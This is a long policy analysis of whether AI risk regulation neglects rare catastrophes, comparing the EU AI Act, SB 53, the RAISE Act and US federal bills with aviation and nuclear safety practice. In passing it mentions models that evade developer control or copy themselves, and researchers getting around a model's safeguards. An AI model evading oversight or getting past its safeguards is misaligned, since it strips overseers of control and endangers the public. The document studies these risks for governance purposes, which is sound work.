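Many companies review their assessments after something has gone wrong. This approach is weak when most of the harm lies in rare events. In one thought experiment, a fire insurer finds the cause of every large fire and prevents that kind of fire from happening again. Fires that used to occur once a year stop within a few years, and once-a-decade fires stop within a few decades. The insurer's record keeps improving, but it has done nothing to prevent the kinds of fire that haven't happened yet.

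In the extreme version, the size of a fire, x, follows a power law, so its probability density is proportional to 1/xᵏ. If k is greater than 1 and at most 2, every fire has a finite cost but the average cost is infinite. Preventing 95% of the fires, starting with the most common, still leaves the average cost infinite.

Real insurers cap their payouts, so their losses are finite, but a milder version of the problem remains. The table assumes that k is 2 and that every fire costs between $1 million and $10 billion.

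| Cost of fire | Share of fires | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1–10 million | 90% | 25% |
| $10–100 million | 9% | 25% |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 0.9% | 25% |
| $1–10 billion | 0.09% | 25% |

An insurer that prevented every fire below $100 million would eliminate 99% of its fires but only half of its expected losses. If it started with ten fires a year, one costing more than $1 billion would occur about every 110 years on average. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) observe in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophes tend to be both rare and fat-tailed in this way, so one that does occur may be extreme.

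The example depends on small and large fires having different causes. If faulty wiring starts both, repairing it after a small fire also prevents some large ones. The AI company should therefore ask what caused each poor forecast as well as what it cost. A review that records only the cost will not distinguish a forecast that went wrong because of faulty weather data, a cause it shares with the blackout, from one that went wrong because somebody left a public holiday out of the calendar.

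Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, is the best argument for acting in advance. Doctors can test a drug with highly uncertain side effects on a few patients and stop if necessary, but nobody can try out a month-long regional blackout. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Switching off the forecasting system is therefore not necessarily the safe choice, because the utilities might handle the next heatwave worse without it.

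### The comfort of a complete file

Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, gives a reason why the engineers who understand the grid might not raise the alarm. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that people will blame the auditor for it. Power argues that many professions had begun to spend more effort on secondary risk. As rules become more detailed, people worry more about being seen to break them and have less time for the danger itself.

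Each person is behaving reasonably. An engineer who completes the template has followed the procedure, and writing a memo about a trillion-dollar blackout would create a document that a lawyer may later use in court.

In the 2009 essay on banks' risk management, Power called rule-based compliance a "cognitively comfortable world", according to Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012). People find it reassuring to check controls and uncomfortable to imagine how things could go wrong. Power also complained that banks overlooked their dependence on one another. This applies to the utilities too, since the blackout happens only if all six go wrong together.

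Power's evidence is mostly observation and interpretation. In the 2004 lecture, he does not compare heavily audited organisations with others, and people at a company with no paperwork might think about blackouts even less. He recommends workplaces where people can report problems without blame, and scenario exercises that stretch people's imagination without trying to predict the future. He does not propose abolishing controls.

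### Aviation and nuclear power

Documentation does not by itself cause neglect of catastrophic risks. Aviation and nuclear power both produce enormous amounts of it, yet their regulators set numerical targets for disasters that almost never happen.

Under American and European rules, any system failure that would cause the loss of an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure roughly from historical records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. At the permitted rate, a fleet that flies five million hours a year would experience a given failure about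 once in 200 years. Manufacturers cannot wait for such accidents, so they estimate how often components fail and combine the probabilities.

One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. The Commission also uses a guideline of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the reactor core. The blackout that the AI company put in the lowest category of its matrix has the same probability.

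The table sets the AI company's process beside practices from these two industries.

| Stage | AI company | Aviation or nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Intended use | Loss of the aircraft or damage to the core |
| Identification | A list of familiar harms | Analysts work back from the accident to its possible causes |
| Scoring | Likelihood score times severity score | The worse the outcome, the lower the permitted probability |
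| Testing | Average performance | Failure rates of components and their combinations |
| Acceptance | The company decides | A regulator sets the standard and approves the design |
| Review | After a costly incident | After a near miss as well |

Neglect of catastrophic scenarios comes from starting with the product's intended use, capping severity, letting the company decide how much risk other people should bear, and waiting for harm before reassessing the risk. Written procedures, records and extensive analysis by the company do not in themselves cause this neglect, since both processes use them. Kaminski points out that nuclear licensing starts from a ban, which the regulator lifts once it considers a reactor safe. The AI rules in the study did not follow that model.

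Near misses show most clearly how injury records differ from estimates of catastrophic risk. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt, so the event would not have appeared in an injury record. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which estimates how close such events come to damaging the core, put the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, roughly 60 times its yearly guideline.

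A numerical target still depends on the earlier stages. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software activated unintentionally in normal flight, so it rated that failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The one-in-a-billion target therefore did not apply, and the software relied on a single sensor at a time. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, so the company's judgement had more influence than the table suggests.

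The calculations can also greatly underestimate risk when failures have a common cause. If three sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. If 1% of failures disable all three at once, the probability rises 10,000-fold, to about one in 100,000. An analyst who assumed that six utilities running the same AI system would fail independently would make this mistake.

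These methods are weaker still against deliberate attacks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that it is generally unjustified to apply methods designed for engineered systems to terrorism, because terrorists research their options before choosing one. An attacker can look for the weakest point in a plant. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, whom Kaminski cites, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

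## Do rules for everyday AI uses leave catastrophe out?

The company in the blackout example could run its risk assessment almost as it liked, though the EU AI Act might limit that freedom if the company sold its forecasting system in Europe. The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes disclosure duties on others, but its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and safety components in transport. Most of these are everyday uses that harm people one at a time when they go wrong.

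### How a use becomes high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what their provider, usually the company that develops them, intends them to do. *Article 6*, the classification rule as published online by the European Commission, gives two routes into the high-risk category. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. AI in many medical devices qualifies this way.

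The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system. A provider can opt out if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons.

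The list covers electricity supply, but only safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that their failure could endanger lives and cause "appreciable disruptions in social and economic activities". This is about as close as the list comes to covering large-scale harm. One of the document's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

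The blackout system is a harder case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance or performance optimisation do not qualify. The company could argue that its software just helps utilities route power efficiently. If regulators agreed, the fire alarm would count as high-risk but not the system that could black out six utilities.

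The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat sales material and technical documents as evidence of a system's purpose, so an advertisement promising fewer outages would weaken the company's claim that its product is an efficiency tool. But the rule still gives the company a reason to make that claim, because the claim, if accepted, would remove the duty to assess the risk of a blackout without reducing the risk.

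### What Article 9 requires

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk throughout each system's life. The Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, but does not specify how to combine the two. A provider could multiply two scores on a matrix, as the forecasting company did, or list scenarios with their probabilities and consequences, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

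The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use its AI system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any others that emerge after the system goes on sale.

A blackout that cuts power to hospitals endangers health, so this wording covers it. Article 9 does not list economic loss among the harms, so it would cover a financial crash that destroyed $1 trillion without injuring anyone only if the crash affected a fundamental right. A lawyer might argue that losing one's savings does. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies, counts damage to property, the environment and infrastructure only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

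The word "reasonably" was a late addition. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered all "foreseeable" risks and required providers to reduce them "as far as possible". The final version requires reduction only as far as is "technically feasible", and legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may now weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. Weighing costs would not necessarily lead providers to neglect catastrophic risks. The Act concerns risks to people, so the company would have to count losses that fall on others. The benefit of the backup system would then easily exceed its cost, even though the system was not worth buying to protect the company alone.

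Cost-benefit analysis is less useful for deciding how hard to look for scenarios nobody has imagined, because the expected loss from a scenario is unknown until someone identifies it. Kaplan and Garrick wanted every list of risk scenarios to include a row labelled "other" for those not yet thought of, and Article 9 has no equivalent. Unforeseen risks enter the assessment mainly through data from the system in use, and a 1-in-10,000-year event will probably leave no such data until it happens.

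The duty is also limited to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or through technical information for its users. The forecasting company could make its software reject implausible weather data, so the blackout is probably within the duty. But read literally, Article 9 does not require a provider to judge whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable if the provider could not reasonably reduce it. In nuclear licensing, by contrast, a danger that the designer cannot reduce is a reason not to build the plant.

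The limit has a sensible purpose, since a software company should not have to answer for a grid that lacks spare capacity. Article 82 of the Act also lets authorities require a company to fix or withdraw a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, though the authorities would have to notice the danger themselves.

Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. Suppose the forecasting company requires sound advice on 99.99% of days and tests the system on 100,000 days drawn at random from realistic conditions. The conditions for the blackout arise on about one day in 3.65 million, so the test has only about a 3% chance of including such a day. Even if it did, one failure in 100,000 would be well within the threshold. The company could instead deliberately test the system on days with bad weather data, which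 Article 9 allows but does not specifically require.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after the provider has reduced it "is judged to be acceptable". It does not say who makes this judgement or set a limit like aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard leaves the judgement to the provider, which must set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The draft deliberately specifies no acceptable levels.

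Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For regulated products, an outside body usually takes part. For most uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider does the assessment itself. Biometric systems are the exception, since their providers need an outside assessor unless they fully apply the official standards. So the forecasting company would certify its own system even if regulators classed it as high-risk.

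National authorities supervise these self-assessments and can demand the documents. They can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine might deter the forecasting company better than a lawsuit, because an authority can impose it for a poor assessment without waiting for a blackout. But the authority would have to show that a blackout was reasonably foreseeable or that the company's criteria were unsound.

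Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, fill in much of the detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its procedures, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026. The standard on risk management was still a draft in May, when national bodies received it for comment.

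The delay gave the EU a reason to postpone the duties. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, no company has to comply with Article 9. Systems put on the market before the new dates will generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

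Nobody can yet test whether companies discount catastrophes under Article 9, because that requires completed assessments and companies do not have to produce any. The draft standard requires providers to identify "risk scenarios" as well as hazards, and to evaluate the overall residual risk as well as each risk separately. These steps could lead a provider to consider the blackout, but the provider could also set criteria under which an event that unlikely is acceptable however much damage it does.

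### Kolt's three gaps

Kolt's criticism of the Act's treatment of catastrophe is the most detailed, but it concerns the Act's drafts. Kolt found that the drafts and the American proposals of the time had gaps in their coverage of general-purpose systems, deliberate misuse and systemic risk, by which Kolt meant damage to social and political institutions. Kolt traced the European gaps to product-safety law, a "fundamentally individualistic" model that focuses on whether a product will hurt its user. Canada's draft AI law had the same focus and defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual.

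| Gap | Kolt's complaint about the EU drafts | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Providers could escape the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions | A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and a disclaimer may not be enough |
| Misuse | The operative text mentioned malicious use only twice and exempted research systems | Providers must evaluate foreseeable misuse, but the research exemption remains |
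| Systemic risk | The rules focused on harm to individual consumers | The general-purpose chapter covers some large-scale risks, but Article 9 still covers only health, safety and fundamental rights |

The final Act narrowed the gap most for general-purpose systems. Kolt had complained that a provider would escape all responsibility if its manual "politely instructs" users to avoid sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

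Kolt also objected that the drafts shifted responsibility from well-funded laboratories to smaller customers less able to check a model's safety. This problem partly remains, because a company that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as credit scoring, takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by supplying information, but not if it clearly ruled out such a change.

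The final Act did less about misuse. The 2021 draft already covered foreseeable misuse, although CEN-CENELEC's draft standard now makes clear that such misuse can be intentional. Kolt's example was a drug-discovery model that researchers adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. The Act still exempts models built purely for scientific research. A commercial version would probably avoid the high-risk duties too, because Annex III does not list drug discovery.

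The Act's high-risk rules do mention large-scale harm. The Act added systems intended to influence elections to the high-risk list. It also requires providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, compared with 15 for most other serious incidents. But this reporting duty begins only after the disruption has happened.

The product model is still a problem when several products cause harm together. Suppose six companies each sell a forecasting system to a different utility, and all six systems are built on the same general-purpose model. Each company might correctly foresee that a failure of its own product would cause a local outage costing $1 billion. If a fault in the shared model made all six systems fail at once, however, the loss would be $1 trillion. The six assessments would add up to $6 billion, or 0.6% of that loss.

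### Risks to the financial system

Finance is an important case of harm from products acting together. Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the "high-risk" category leaves out systemic risk in the financial sense, the risk of a whole system failing. Banks buy much of their AI from a few large technology companies, so one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once. Firms that use similar models may also make the same mistakes. Academics gave the Basel Committee a similar warning in 2001, that banks with similar risk models would all sell at the same time.

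Keller and colleagues rejected several defences of the omission. They did not think that keeping the Act neutral between technologies, or proportionate to the risk, justified it. Nor did they think macroprudential regulation, which protects the stability of the financial system as a whole, already covered the problem. Supervisors could designate a large bank as systemically important, but they faced practical and legal obstacles in doing the same to an AI supplier.

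They were writing about the proposal as it stood in February 2023, but the final Act changed little on this point. The main financial uses on its high-risk list, Annex III, are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, both of which affect individual customers. The Act treats a system that wrongly refuses one person a loan as high-risk, but not a trading model that leads fifty funds to sell the same bonds on the same morning. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and trading does not fit easily into any of them.

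Other EU law has covered part of the gap since then. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that many firms depend on. It addresses outages and cyberattacks, but not the sell-offs that trading models can cause even when they work as designed.

### The American framework and the international standard

Voluntary guidance has fewer legal limits on its scope, so it can include harms that the AI Act leaves out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks and to map, measure and manage them. Its examples of harm include damage to the global financial system, which Article 9 of the Act does not mention.

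The framework also refers directly to catastrophe, advising that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. It sensibly warns that a risk is not necessarily low because it cannot be measured, and tells organisations to document the risks they cannot measure. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk.

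Kolt argued that the framework paid "lip service" to societal risks without explaining how to deal with them. The criticism is fair, since the 2023 document covers catastrophe only briefly. Organisations also choose their own risk tolerance, and no federal law makes them stop. Kolt thought the framework could gain force if governments wrote it into purchasing contracts, or if courts and insurers came to expect compliance.

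ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct its mistakes. Outside auditors can certify this management system, but not the safety of any particular product. The standard includes a control on assessing effects on society, under which a conscientious utility supplier could record the blackout. But the organisation sets its own risk criteria, and a certificate shows only that it has a sound process for applying them. The supplier could hold a valid certificate and still use the matrix that ranked the blackout below a poor forecast.

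### Should product rules cover catastrophes at all?

Defenders of the Act can reply that product rules are meant to address product harms. A company that sells CV-sorting software knows a lot about unfair hiring but very little about pandemics, so making it write about mass casualties would add paperwork without making anyone safer. Other parts of the Act deal with catastrophe, especially the chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how that chapter's code of practice makes developers assign responsibility for systemic risk.

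This is a good answer to anyone who expects Article 9 to prevent every AI disaster, and it explains why the omission of catastrophe from that article is not in itself evidence of neglect. It is a weaker answer for catastrophes that do not involve a general-purpose model. For example, the forecasting system might be a small program trained only on weather and electricity data. A specialised chemistry model could help someone design a weapon without being general-purpose or appearing in Annex III, so it would probably fall outside both sets of rules.

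Laws for particular industries cover some of these cases. Since 2019 EU law has required governments to prepare for electricity crises, including ones that cross borders. Grid planners are better placed than a software company to think about a regional blackout. But they can plan for this one only if they know that six neighbouring utilities rely on the same software, and Article 9 does not require the company to tell them.

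## Do the laws written for the most capable AI models close the gap?

The EU's high-risk rules leave most catastrophic risks to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Three American states have also passed laws for developers of the most capable models, and members of Congress have proposed more. These laws are the strongest evidence against the claim that compliance-centred regulation neglects catastrophic risk. They are compliance-centred, since they mostly require a developer to write a safety plan, follow it and report on it, and they target large-scale harm.

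### How the EU defines systemic risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Examples in the Act's preamble include help with making weapons, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

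Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, one such chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about twelve days. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, although it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users.

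Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Most of the detail is in a separate Code of Practice, because Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk.

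### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55, while one that does not sign has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

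Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, the developer must first identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people on a large scale; and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down the model. The developer must also look for others, starting from the Act's broad categories, such as public health. A developer that considered only harms already on record would break the Code, because the compulsory risks include harms that have not yet happened, such as someone using an AI model to start a pandemic.

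For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios describing how the harm would come about. For example, a small group with some laboratory training might use the model's advice to grow and release a dangerous virus. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

Next, the developer gathers evidence by reviewing research, past incidents and forecasts, and by testing the model, for example to see whether novices plan laboratory work better with it than with a search engine. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This testing and the search for further risks are the closest any of these laws comes to the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick wanted in every list of scenarios. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer cannot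 find anyone qualified.

With this evidence, the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It must use "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define this phrase. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate". The Code also accepts a risk matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", the kind of grid in which the blackout ranked below a poor forecast.

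A crude estimate matters less here than in the blackout example, because the developer's acceptance criteria depend mainly on capabilities. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer sets measurable "tiers", one of which might be "can guide a novice through every step of making a known virus". Such a tier describes what the model can do, not how often someone will misuse it, so the virus scenario cannot be excluded merely because it is unlikely. The developer must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something and the model may improve afterwards.

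The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has written itself. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced it, which can mean holding back the model or withdrawing it. The Code sets no numerical limits like those that regulators set for aircraft and reactors.

Finally, the developer should give the Commission's AI Office a document explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The document is due by the time the model goes on sale, but the full version may be up to 15 working days late if the developer sends an interim one. The developer also has two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

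There is some evidence that capability tiers can change what a company does. In May 2025, before the Code existed, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and against misuse for biological weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for these protections, but it could not rule this out. The harm they guarded against had no precedent, so the decision is some evidence against the claim that such harms are discounted. However, Anthropic was following its own policy, which it was free to change.

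### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is the same as under the high-risk rules. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, which is too short a time to show how strictly it will use them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

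The Commission does not approve models in advance, so it might not read the developer's report until customers are already using the model. A recall would not work for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can collect the copies. Recalls work well for products such as faulty toasters because the manufacturer can collect them, and most have not yet hurt anyone.

### California's SB 53

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

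- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 explicitly addresses catastrophe, but its definition leaves out several kinds of causes. In the blackout example, no one builds a weapon, and the forecasting system commits no crime and stays under human control. The blackout would therefore fall outside the definition even if the system ran on one of the most capable models.

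The law also doesn't count a fall in share values as property damage. If trading models set off a crash that wiped $1 trillion off share values, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. The law doesn't combine damage from separate incidents either, so 30 unrelated cyberattacks costing $100 million each would do $3 billion of damage without meeting the definition. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, lacked this single-incident condition.

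The word "material" could matter more for very unlikely events, because SB 53 does not specify whether a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster is material. In the securities case *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court that applied this test to SB 53 might well find a tiny chance of a trillion-dollar loss material, but a court that took "material" to mean "fairly likely" would not.

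SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, reduce the risks and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, since a model could evade control or help with an attack before its release.

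Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can also reduce its risk of breaking its framework by committing to less, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication discourages this, because customers, journalists and employees can compare companies' frameworks.

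### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely, including its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

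The RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in how it is administered. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and lets the office write further rules.

Removing the ban was a policy choice, so it is not neglect in the sense used here. Without the ban, the regulator in both states can punish a company for breaking its promises but cannot block a release on the grounds that the model is too dangerous. Illinois has since enacted a law of the same general kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

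### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has passed no equivalent law. According to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The same month, however, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards.

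By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan later revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes its definition of catastrophic risk largely from SB 53, including the single incident and the exclusion of share prices. Unlike SB 53, it states what level of risk is acceptable. A developer has to reduce the risk enough that the model's anticipated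 benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. On a natural reading, a model is acceptable if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss. This test satisfies parity, because it weighs a rare disaster by its expected loss.

A test that weighs a model's benefits against its expected harm can still permit a great deal of risk. Suppose that a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes without further safeguards. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the probability would save an expected $5 billion a year, but the developer would not need it to pass. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk its developer can leave in place and still pass.

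In the July version, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to check whether their safeguards met the standard. Regulators would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. OFHEO never updated its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it was under no similar pressure to do so.

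The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. The official in charge could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though better training methods make smaller models more capable every year.

The July bill would also produce better information about near misses. Under California law, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill would require a report even if nobody was hurt. Similarly, the nuclear regulator took an interest in the hole at Davis-Besse, which injury records would have missed because it hurt nobody.

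The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer challenged it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico's report that Anthropic has privately offered Congress a draft with a similar trigger, a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm above the familiar thresholds.

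An imminence test suits emergencies better than tail risks. Hazard B, with its 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss, is no more imminent this year than in any other, so a regulator might never be able to act on it. Emergency powers of this kind need a separate process alongside them for persistent, low-probability risks.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. When the evidence is thin, a licensing system like this puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough, as in nuclear power. Under an emergency power, the government has to show that the model is dangerous. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot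 Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in that direction. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

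The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could use this power to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. No other bill addresses how fast capabilities grow. That speed matters for catastrophic risk because a test gives little reassurance about a system that has become much more capable since the test.

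SAFE's main weakness is delay. The power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. The sponsors describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so states could keep stricter rules in the meantime. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills in its current form.

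### Who sets the scenarios and the limit

The table compares the laws in Europe and the two largest American states to have acted with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophe | Yes, as part of "systemic risk" | Yes, with three permitted causes | Yes, with three permitted causes |
| Requires scenarios with no precedent | Yes | Only indirectly, through thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Only indirectly, as in the states |
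| Prescribes a method | Prescribes the steps but not the methods | No | Regulators would set minimum requirements |
| Who sets the scenarios | The developer, with four compulsory risks | The developer | The developer, with checks by a verifier |
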